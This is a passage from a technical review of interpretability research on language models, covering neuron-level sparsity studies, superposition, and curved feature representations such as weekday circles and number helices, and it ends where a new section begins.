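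Some of the older pessimism about individual neurons may have arisen because earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used the vector that the feed-forward part adds to the residual stream, instead of the activations of the neurons that produce it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the right verb form, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce the model's preference when all other units were held at their average values.

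Sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of entries from the output vector. With a better method for ranking the units, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect match, about as few units as with a sparse autoencoder. The entries of the output vector are a useful control because the architecture gives no single entry a special role, whereas each neuron applies its own non-linear step. Neurons therefore did much better than arbitrary axes, though on a narrow grammatical task. In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state that a given city is in. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that mapped the city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

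### Ninety per cent of poles

In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, said that preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, suggested that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so with two poles per neuron, nearly 3 million poles would have one main job.

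A neuron with one main job can also respond to related things. Cammarata describes a neuron that, during training, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history connects the meanings, though someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic. Another neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to things like other voyages and steam engines.

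The percentage depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one or two. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough guide. The percentage also depends on counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A neuron that responded to dogs when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two clean poles, although it stores two unrelated features on one line, like the opposite pairs in the toy model of superposition. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects changes in the tools and in what researchers count, as well as changes in the models.

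### Removing weak activations and predicting strong ones

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Tigges also led the earlier study of sentiment directions. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts.

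First, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every run. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%.

The study then traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later parts of the model used it. Activations with similar causes and effects were grouped into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for instance, responded to Colorado and had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method can group two kinds of text that the model handles in the same way, even if a person sees no connection between them. The study also concludes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

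Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. This is a fairly easy test, because the description "Colorado" would separate travel guides to Denver from most random passages even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's rivers.

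In a harder test, a model had to estimate from a neuron's description how strongly it activated on each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the original model's predictions, and then put the estimated activations in its place. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

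A short description of a neuron is impressive only if a random mixture of neurons would be harder to describe. Korznikov and colleagues had found that random directions did surprisingly well in their tests of sparse autoencoders, so Tigges and colleagues also included random-direction baselines. These baselines matter less for the sparsity result, because the experiment by Arora and colleagues already suggests that neurons have an advantage over arbitrary axes.

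### What a neuron contributes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. They read each neuron's fixed vector with the J-lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

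One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) gives automated descriptions of all of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons. Its description of this neuron is based on the texts that activate it and does not include the name "John".

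A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, because a neuron could promote one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative without contributing both at once. The J-lens may also miss content that the model uses but could not put into words.

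Judging neurons by their outputs as well as their inputs also makes it easier to find a common theme. As with the Othello labels, a new description needs support beyond the activations that suggested it, and interventions provide some. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. In the second part of their study, single neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, these neurons were chosen because they matched a particular concept, so they may be clearer than typical ones.

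### Objections to the new results

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. The test kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose:

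| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues kept also excludes one always-on expert, which they did not prune. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, or 12% if the test ranked all the active neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens by type. Clustering the same tokens made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and expected that the result might differ there.

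The results may also depend on the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether they would hold for nonsense, for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or for patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A 2.9% rise in average loss could hide a much larger rise on rare texts. If a feature matters in only one text out of 10,000, removing it barely changes the average.

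Other researchers doubted that the essay changes much. According to the summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand under 0.01% of the best models' internal processes. Neel Nanda, who led the reanalysis of Othello-GPT, found the work interesting but not a significant update. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, which outsiders can now examine for themselves. A useful next step would be to have raters judge both neurons and random directions without knowing which are which.

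### What happens to superposition

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, the image-recognition network where researchers had found the best-known examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. Most neurons were also easy to interpret in versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific kinds. If networks mainly used superposition to cope with having too few neurons, the small versions should have had neurons that combined cars with unrelated things.

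These results are about neurons in an image network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in a language model's residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference.

Clean neurons make superposition in the residual stream more likely. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If most of these neurons have distinct meanings, a single layer writes more than three times as many meaningful directions as there are dimensions, and the whole model over 100 times as many, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, regard neurons as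 polysemantic, but point out that even perfectly clean units would interfere with each other when they communicate through the residual stream.

The neuron results support the linear representation hypothesis by adding perhaps millions of directions in a single model, without the worry that a sparse autoencoder invented them. But they also weaken a main reason to look for far more features than a model has neurons, which was superposition among neurons. If networks with limited space learn broader concepts instead of many specific ones, a model could identify a San Francisco coffee shop by combining those concepts, without the separate direction that Olah's estimate of a billion features assumed.

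Shone and Dunlap's results on facts fit this picture. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If this picture is right, rare linear features are a less convincing explanation for the errors that sparse autoencoders leave, and some other structure must explain more of them. This is far from settled, because those autoencoders were mostly applied to the residual stream, where superposition remains likely.

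### Features spread over many neurons

Each of these studies asks whether single neurons have meanings. A model can have neurons with clear meanings and also have features that exist only in the combined output of many neurons. The activity counts suggest that such combinations matter. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer, and they write into 5,376 dimensions. If they all wrote at equal strength in random directions, the typical interference would be

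$$\sqrt{\frac{4600}{5376}} \approx 0.93$$

of a single neuron's strength, compared with 0.11 in the earlier example with 50 active features. Real activations are very unequal, so later layers can probably still read the strongest ones. But they could hardly read most of the others one by one. Those neurons probably matter through directions to which many of them contribute together.

A combination of neurons can also be multi-dimensional. Twelve neurons could cover the compass circle just as twelve latents could, and each neuron would pass an audit. A high share of clean neurons is therefore very weak evidence against features that are non-linear in sense (a).

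The results are slightly more relevant to codes that break scaling, such as the onion code, in which a vector's length stands for position. The architecture allows such codes, because the sum of neuron outputs is linear however later layers use it. But if a neuron's strength stood for something other than how clearly its concept was present, a short description of the concept should predict that strength poorly. The simulations by Tigges and colleagues predicted the strength of strong activations fairly well, although they repaired only about three quarters of the repairable damage.

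Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. Researchers could answer it by grouping neurons that write into the same small subspace and checking whether their joint output forms a line, a curve or a set of separate points as the input changes.

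## Curved and multi-dimensional features found in language models

Latents or neurons can each have a clear meaning and still form a curve together. Researchers have found curves in language models for weekdays, numbers, positions in a line of text, colours and ages, among other things, and several studies have shown that the model uses the curve. These findings are the main evidence against the idea that every feature has its own single direction. They are less informative about whether features add up or can be read linearly.

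### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues, whose definition separates true multi-dimensional features from ones that split into simpler parts, also developed a way to search for the true ones. They used sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small and the open model Mistral 7B. Two latents can't cover a circle efficiently, because both would have to be active for most points on it, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. An autoencoder is more likely to learn many latents that point at different parts of the circle, with similar directions for neighbouring parts. The researchers therefore grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes they formed.

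They also gave each group two scores. The first measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other after the points are rotated to make the coordinates as independent as possible. A score near zero suggests two independent features. The second is the largest share of points that lie close to a single straight line. A high share suggests two features that are rarely active together, because the points where only one is active fall along a line. Out of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. Each formed a circle with its members in order.

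GPT-2 doesn't seem to do arithmetic with its circles. It got 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" right, hardly better than guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. The researchers therefore tested whether Mistral and Llama use their circles for this arithmetic.

They found a plane in which the activations for the starting day formed a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point on that circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. Two coordinates therefore held nearly all the information about the starting day that the model used for the sum.

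In Mistral, they also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, up to twice its normal radius, and the answer depended on the angle. This tests the effect of rescaling, which a plot of the circle cannot do. The result suggests that the distance from the centre does not change which day the model represents. If so, the weekday circle is non-linear only in sense (a).

### Seven successful probes for one circle

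We can place the seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart. A linear probe for Monday can take the dot product of the activation with Monday's own vector, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

| Day | Reading of the Monday probe |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

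A threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday alone, because in the plane it is a straight line that cuts one corner off a seven-sided shape. A line can cut off each of the other corners too, so seven probes, one for each day, can all be perfectly accurate. A researcher who trained them could report seven linear features without noticing the circle.

These seven features would not be independent, however. If Monday and Wednesday were both active at strength 1, their vectors would add up to a vector of length 1.25 pointing exactly at Tuesday. The Tuesday probe would read 1.25, while the Monday and Wednesday probes would each read 0.78, just below the threshold. The code works as long as an activation needs to represent only one day at a time. A straight line also can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because they aren't neighbours on the circle. Within the plane, "Monday,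 Wednesday or Friday" is therefore non-linear in sense (c), though a real activation may have further dimensions that make it readable.

Ordinary linear features can also form a circle, as the months do in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. The same circle appears without a network, in a standard statistical summary of which months occur in the same passages. In a small artificial example with twelve cyclically related features, the circle disappeared once the network had enough dimensions to store each feature separately.

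The experiments on Mistral are stronger evidence than such a picture, because they show that the two coordinates are enough for a calculation. Mistral also uses the space between the days, with its activation for "very late on Monday" lying towards Tuesday and the one for "very early on Monday" towards Sunday. Someone could still describe the first as a lot of Monday plus a little Tuesday, so even with this result, we don't have to treat the circle as a single feature.

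### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have an order, but they also have repeating patterns, such as their last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for both in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, the activations for the numbers from 0 to 99 varied most along a direction that tracked the number's size. They also repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers added a period of 100 and modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

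$$h(a) = C\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]^{\top} \quad\text{with } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The list has nine entries, which are $a$ itself and a cosine and a sine for each period, and the matrix $C$ turns them into an activation. With a single period, the points would form a helix, with $a$ setting the height. Each part can contribute to a sum such as 38 + 47. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 5. The circle with period 100 distinguishes 85 from 75, and the straight part, $a$, distinguishes 85 from 185.

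To test the formula, they gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong number in it, replaced that number's activation with the formula's value for the right number, and measured how far the model's output shifted towards the right answer. They compared this with inserting the real activation, only the part of it along its nine main directions of variation, or a nine-term polynomial in $a$.

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
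|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| remainder of $a \div 2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any ordering. But the nine main directions did better than the helix on the last three tasks, so the model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

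Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. They suspect the model combines the angles with the same trigonometric rule as the small networks trained on clock arithmetic, but they could not isolate that step. They report preliminary evidence that GPT-J would add less accurately if it used only the straight part of the helix, because that part is noisy.

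The helix is non-linear in sense (a), and we can read the number linearly from its straight part. Scaling is more of a problem, because if we double the whole vector for 20, the angles stay the same but the straight part now gives 40. The vector's length therefore can't simply measure how strongly the number is present, which puts the helix near the borderline with sense (b). A direction for latitude has the same problem, but researchers usually count it as linear.

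### Counting characters to the end of a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. To predict where a line breaks, a model has to track how many characters the line already has, compare that with the maximum, and check whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

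Researchers averaged a model's activations for each count of characters so far, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of its variation in six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a study that used only the probe would have reported a linear feature. Ten latents covered the curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. For most counts, two latents were active.

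Removing the curve's main dimensions from an early layer greatly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the six coordinates with the averages for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The model therefore uses this small subspace to predict line breaks.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve suits the task better than either a line or a separate direction for each count. To keep 150 counts distinguishable on a line, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart using vectors of about equal length, and it needs far fewer dimensions than 150 separate directions would.

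The other reason is that the model has to compare the current count with the line width. An attention head rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Their dot product is then largest when the line is nearly full. If each number were represented along a single direction, a linear map could only rescale it, and the dot product would keep growing instead of peaking where the numbers match.

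This study also tested whether curved features combine by addition. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The researchers added the average vectors for the two quantities and found that a flat boundary separates the sums where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. The curves are non-linear in sense (a), but they combine by addition well enough for a single weighted sum to predict whether the word fits.

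T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* followed up on this work in open models and also found latents that each activate over a limited range of positions. Automatically written descriptions of those latents often missed their role in counting.

### Colours, ages and expected numbers

Bhalla and colleagues looked for curves in Llama 3.1 8B by filling sentence templates with different colours, ages, temperatures or days and recording the activations at layer 19. Ages and temperatures formed smooth curves. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue changing around the bowl and lightness varying smoothly. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the average activation for one value to the average for another, the model's answers changed smoothly, for example when it had to name a colour from its numerical code.

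Some researchers describe activations as an *additive mixture of manifolds*. Each activation is the sum of one point from each curve or surface that is currently active, and an ordinary linear feature is the special case in which the curve is a straight ray. They use this as a working assumption and do not claim that networks satisfy it exactly. They call the word "manifold" partly convention and "partly hope", since the data show only that the activations appear to lie on such shapes.

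Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) put addition to a harder test in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right average and spread. The activations traced one curve when the researchers varied the average from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed, and another when they varied the spread with the average fixed.

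Linear probes could tell nine averages apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But no single direction worked for the whole range, and a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 did worse the further it was moved along the curve.

The researchers then tried to predict the activations for new combinations of average and spread. They started from the activation for an average of 500 and a spread of 100, then added the shift for the new average and the shift for the new spread. The predictions did not match the real activations, possibly because the two properties interact.

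If average and spread are two features, this result is evidence against composition as addition. But they could be the two coordinates of a single feature, a curved surface that still adds to unrelated features. In that case, the surface is non-linear only in sense (a). The experiment does not test how the surface combines with anything else, so we can't tell from it which description is right.

### Steering along a curve

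On the weekday circle, a straight path from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre. Halfway along, the activation is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, so it represents the day only weakly. The angle also changes unevenly, by 12 degrees in the first quarter of the path, 131 degrees in the middle half and 12 degrees in the last quarter. The model should therefore switch abruptly from Monday to Thursday, with only a short stretch of the path corresponding to the days between.

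In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each weekday, month, letter or age and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved activations from one value to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answers went through the intermediate values in order. Along the straight line, the answers jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became more likely than any of the values.

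To compare steering along the curve with steering along a straight line, the researchers measured how far the model's answer probabilities deviated from those it produces without steering. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. For ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. On average, curved steering did 2.8 times better. The researchers also searched for activations that would move the answers smoothly from value to value, without requiring them to follow the curve. The resulting paths were closer to the curve than straight lines were.

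Both methods start and end at the same activations, so the advantage concerns only the values in between. The comparison also can't distinguish a curved feature from a set of separate directions. If the seven days had seven perpendicular directions, a path through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday would still produce those days in order, and a straight path from Monday to Thursday would still skip them. The distances between the averages are better evidence for a curve. Seven perpendicular directions of equal length would put all the days equally far apart. In Llama, even the straight-line distances between weekdays correlated at 0.89 with the distances between the model's answers, and distances along the curve correlated at 0.99.

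Curved steering has a clearer practical benefit in the study by Sarfati and colleagues, who tried to move the model's expected average from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. A straight push towards the activation for 700 reached the right average but made the spread much too large, while following the curve kept the spread close to its original value.

The evidence is thinner for behaviours without a natural order. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that a curved steering method beat a linear one in some cases, including on questions about a model's willingness to accept correction. In that dataset, different groups of activations had different best steering directions and needed pushes of different sizes. This could mean that the model represents the behaviour along a curve, or that the dataset mixes several linear features, as in the earlier example of questions about shutdown and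 retraining.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the loss of ability under strong steering to activations moving outside the region where they normally lie. This explanation doesn't depend on a feature's shape, since pushing a linear feature too far beyond its normal range would also cause the loss. Curved steering does better for intermediate values of ordered concepts and can avoid some side effects, but these studies don't show that it is better in general.

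### Which senses the known cases support

| Feature | Main models | Causal evidence | Sense of "non-linear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | moving the activation around the circle changes the answer | (a) |
| Numbers in addition | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | the helix can replace most of the activation | (a), near the borderline with (b) |
| Characters in a line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | changing six coordinates moves the line break | (a) |
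| Colours, ages, temperatures | Llama 3.1 8B | moving between averages changes answers smoothly | (a) |
| Average and spread of a list | Llama 3.2 1B | moving along the curve changes the average | (a), or a failure of addition if they are two features |

None of these examples shows that a large language model has a feature that breaks addition or that no weighted sum can read. The average and spread of a list come closest to breaking addition. The others all lie in small subspaces, so other features could be added to them, but only the line-break study directly tested addition between curved features.

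A survey by Lee and colleagues lists counterexamples that include the weekday circles, the number helices, and a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. The only code it lists that is based on a vector's size comes from small recurrent networks. It also lists a "centroid affinity" representation for the token "an" in GPT-2 Large. The name suggests that closeness to a reference point matters more than position along a direction, which would fit neither sense (a) nor an ordinary linear feature.

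There are other possible exceptions in large models, such as the facts about chief executives and the part of the reconstruction error that a linear map can't predict. Nobody has yet shown what form that information takes.

### Linear features or curved objects

On one view, these discoveries are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. They contradict only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, and Olah's definition no longer includes that claim. Engels and colleagues propose a revised superposition hypothesis in which an activation is still a sum of many rarely active features, but some features have more than one dimension. On this view, researchers can keep most of their methods and look for small subspaces as well as single directions.

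The other view is that the curve is the proper unit and each individual direction captures only part of it. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a latent covering a small part of a curve can have a misleading description, and that pushing an activation along that latent's direction moves it off the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues want to search for the right geometry instead of the right direction.

The two views make nearly the same predictions about whether a weighted sum can detect Monday. They differ more in how they explain a calculation. A single rotation of a curve can line up every character count with the matching line width, but describing the same operation with separate latents takes a long list of connections between ranges of counts and ranges of widths. Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions and call the extra parts in the latent description a "complexity tax". They also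 point out that describing the curve takes a lot of work and is practical mainly for quantities that researchers already know how to measure.

The curved description is therefore better for understanding how a model adds numbers or compares lengths, because it explains why the parts are arranged as they are. But this does not make the features non-linear in senses (b) or (c), since a curve can still combine with other features by addition.

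### How curved features turn into hundreds of linear ones

Feature counts depend heavily on the unit being counted. Suppose a model has 90 straight features and 10 curved ones, and a sparse autoencoder covers each straight feature with one latent and each curved feature with 30, for a total of 390 latents. Every latent has a fixed direction and might have a good description, such as "early March" or "about 50 characters into the line". A researcher who examines the latents one at a time will count 390 linear features and no curved ones, although a tenth of the model's features are curved.

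In this example, 77% of the apparently linear features are pieces of curves. A larger dictionary makes the miscount worse. With 60 latents per curve, the total rises to 690, although the model hasn't changed. The figure of 30 latents per curve is only an illustration. The character count in Claude had ten latents, and with ten per curve the total would be 190.

Covering a curve with many latents in this way is called *tiling*. An autoencoder could instead use a few latents that together span the curve's subspace and are active along the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly a mixture of the two, which they call *dilution*. Many latents covered overlapping parts of the same curve, and rebuilding a curve took well over the minimum number of latents. On the curve for calendar years, some latents responded to a decade and others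 to a final digit, which made them active every ten years.

Researchers can recover the curves by checking which latents are active together and which exclude each other. Latents for neighbouring parts of a curve are often active together, while latents for distant parts rarely are. In Llama, these patterns worked better than similarity of direction for identifying the latents for colours, days and temperatures. Engels and colleagues had used similarity of direction. They found few interpretable multi-dimensional features and could not say whether few exist or their method missed them.

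With the newer method, Bhalla and colleagues found the curves for temperature and colour again without labels, along with a curve for political bias. They also found a curve they had not known about, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

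## How far the linear findings lower the odds of non-linear features

Bhalla and colleagues found that last curve only because they had stopped examining latents one at a time. Most searches still look for single directions, and researchers have found millions this way. Some conclude that undiscovered features are probably linear too.

Several kinds of evidence support this conclusion besides the number of linear features found. Researchers had theoretical reasons to expect linear features before most of the experiments. They have since found directions with clear meanings using probes, steering, sparse autoencoders and studies of neurons, which all have different weaknesses. Other kinds of network have such directions too. In some image generators, moving along one direction adds sunglasses to a face. And when Othello-GPT seemed to store its board non-linearly, Olah correctly predicted that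 the underlying code was linear. If non-linear features were common, researchers should have come across more of them by accident in all this work.

That last step assumes that the methods would have detected them. The methods also agree with each other less than they seem to. Yao and colleagues give the example of a well-known study of refusal, in which researchers added a vector to activations at its full length and, in a separate experiment, removed the part of the activations that lay along the vector's line. Both experiments worked, and both count as evidence for a single "refusal direction". But only the first depends on the vector's length, so they test different claims. Results from probes, steering and sparse autoencoders differ at least as much, so we can't simply count them all as confirmations of one hypothesis.

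### Smith's objection

Smith, who separated the weak form of the hypothesis from the strong one, thinks a long list of linear features supports only the weak form. Researchers began with a model of how networks store information, built tools around it and found examples that fit. Those examples alone aren't enough to conclude that everything else in the network is like them.

Smith also doubts that a network has to store all its knowledge as features. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose one move over another because it searched far ahead and the first move led to better positions. It stores the decision somewhere, but it may not store the reason in any single place. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A language model might likewise follow a rule through the joint effect of many small steps, with no activation that represents the rule. Such a rule wouldn't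 be a feature at all, so it wouldn't be a non-linear feature in any of the three senses, but a complete list of directions would still leave out part of the model's knowledge.

In a later review of the 2024 essay, Smith wrote that its conclusion should have been stated more confidently, and that a better title would have said that the strong hypothesis *is* wrong. The essay discussed two ideas together: that networks store nearly everything along directions, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. Smith's extra confidence applies mainly to versions of the hypothesis that include the second idea. Smith calls the first idea by itself more defensible, though still doubtful.

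Braun reaches a similar verdict, calling the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. But the strong claim requires all features to be linear, universal, scalable and disentangled directions, so a single feature that fails one of these conditions is enough to refute it. Neither verdict gives an estimate of how many features are non-linear.

### One tally, three conclusions

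We can put Smith's objection into numbers. Suppose researchers examine 100 concepts in a model and report 97 linear features and 3 non-linear ones. We want to know the share $p$ of all the model's features that are non-linear. Suppose also that we start by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so our expected share is 50%.

In the best case, the researchers chose the concepts without regard to their method, and their tests recognise both kinds of feature equally well. The probability of the tally is then proportional to $p^3(1-p)^{97}$, and the expected share becomes

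$$\frac{3+1}{100+2} \approx 4\%$$

There is a 95% chance that the true share of non-linear features lies between about 1% and 8%. So a hundred concepts would be enough to make non-linear features look rare, even though the model may have millions of features. But a hundred concepts would be only weak evidence that *all* features are linear. Even if all 100 had been linear, the same calculation gives only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the next million would all be linear too.

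Now suppose the 97 linear features came from a sparse autoencoder and the 3 non-linear ones from separate searches for curves. A sparse autoencoder can return only directions, so it would return 97 of them whether 1% or 90% of the model's features were non-linear. The ratio of 97 to 3 reflects how much effort researchers put into each kind of search. We can't use it to estimate the share of features that are non-linear, except to rule out 0% and 100%, so our estimate stays at about 50%.

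Most real searches probably fall somewhere in between. Imagine a model with 700 linear features and 300 non-linear ones, and a search that finds every linear feature but only a tenth of the others. It returns 700 linear features and 30 non-linear ones, so the non-linear share appears to be about 4% when it is really 30%. The size of the error depends on how much harder the non-linear features are to find:

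| Chance of finding a non-linear feature, compared with a linear one | True share that would look like 4% |
|---|---|
| the same | 4% |
| half | 8% |
| a tenth | 29% |
| a hundredth | 81% |

A larger sample doesn't correct this and would only make researchers more certain of the wrong number. With 9,700 linear features and 300 non-linear ones, the best-case calculation would put the non-linear share between 2.7% and 3.4%. If non-linear features are a tenth as easy to find, the true share is about 24%.

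### Which studies come close to a fair sample

Sparse autoencoders and the neuron studies belong to the second case, because every latent and neuron has a fixed direction by design, and even random networks yield some latents with good descriptions. AxBench does too, because its 500 concepts came from sparse autoencoder latents. We can learn a great deal from these studies about what the directions mean, but almost nothing about what share of features have no direction.

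Steering is more informative because it can fail. But researchers rarely report a failure as evidence of a non-linear feature, because other explanations are usually possible.

The comparison of five classifiers on 113 datasets comes closest to the first case. Its questions came from existing datasets rather than a list of known directions, and three of the classifiers could have used a non-linear code. The comparisons for places and dates have the same strengths. In BlueDot's puzzle, a linear and a non-linear probe together exposed the one non-linear feature among eight, which shows that this design can work.

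Even these studies sampled only concepts that already had labels. Such concepts tend to be common and, as the results of Merullo and colleagues suggest, more often linear. The samples are therefore fair with respect to the method but don't represent the model's features as a whole.

They may also have had too few examples. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for bias in language models at typical audit sample sizes. Fitting chance patterns hurt the non-linear probes more than their flexibility helped. Compared with the linear probe, the median AUC was 0.068 lower for one kind of non-linear probe and 0.015 lower for small neural networks. A non-linear code would have to raise AUC by that much for the more flexible probe to match the linear one. The paper recommends calculating beforehand the smallest effect a study could detect, and reporting a null result from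 too small a sample as inconclusive. By that standard, if a linear probe beats a non-linear one on a thousand examples, that is only modest evidence that the activations contain nothing non-linear.

### Simple properties take up more space

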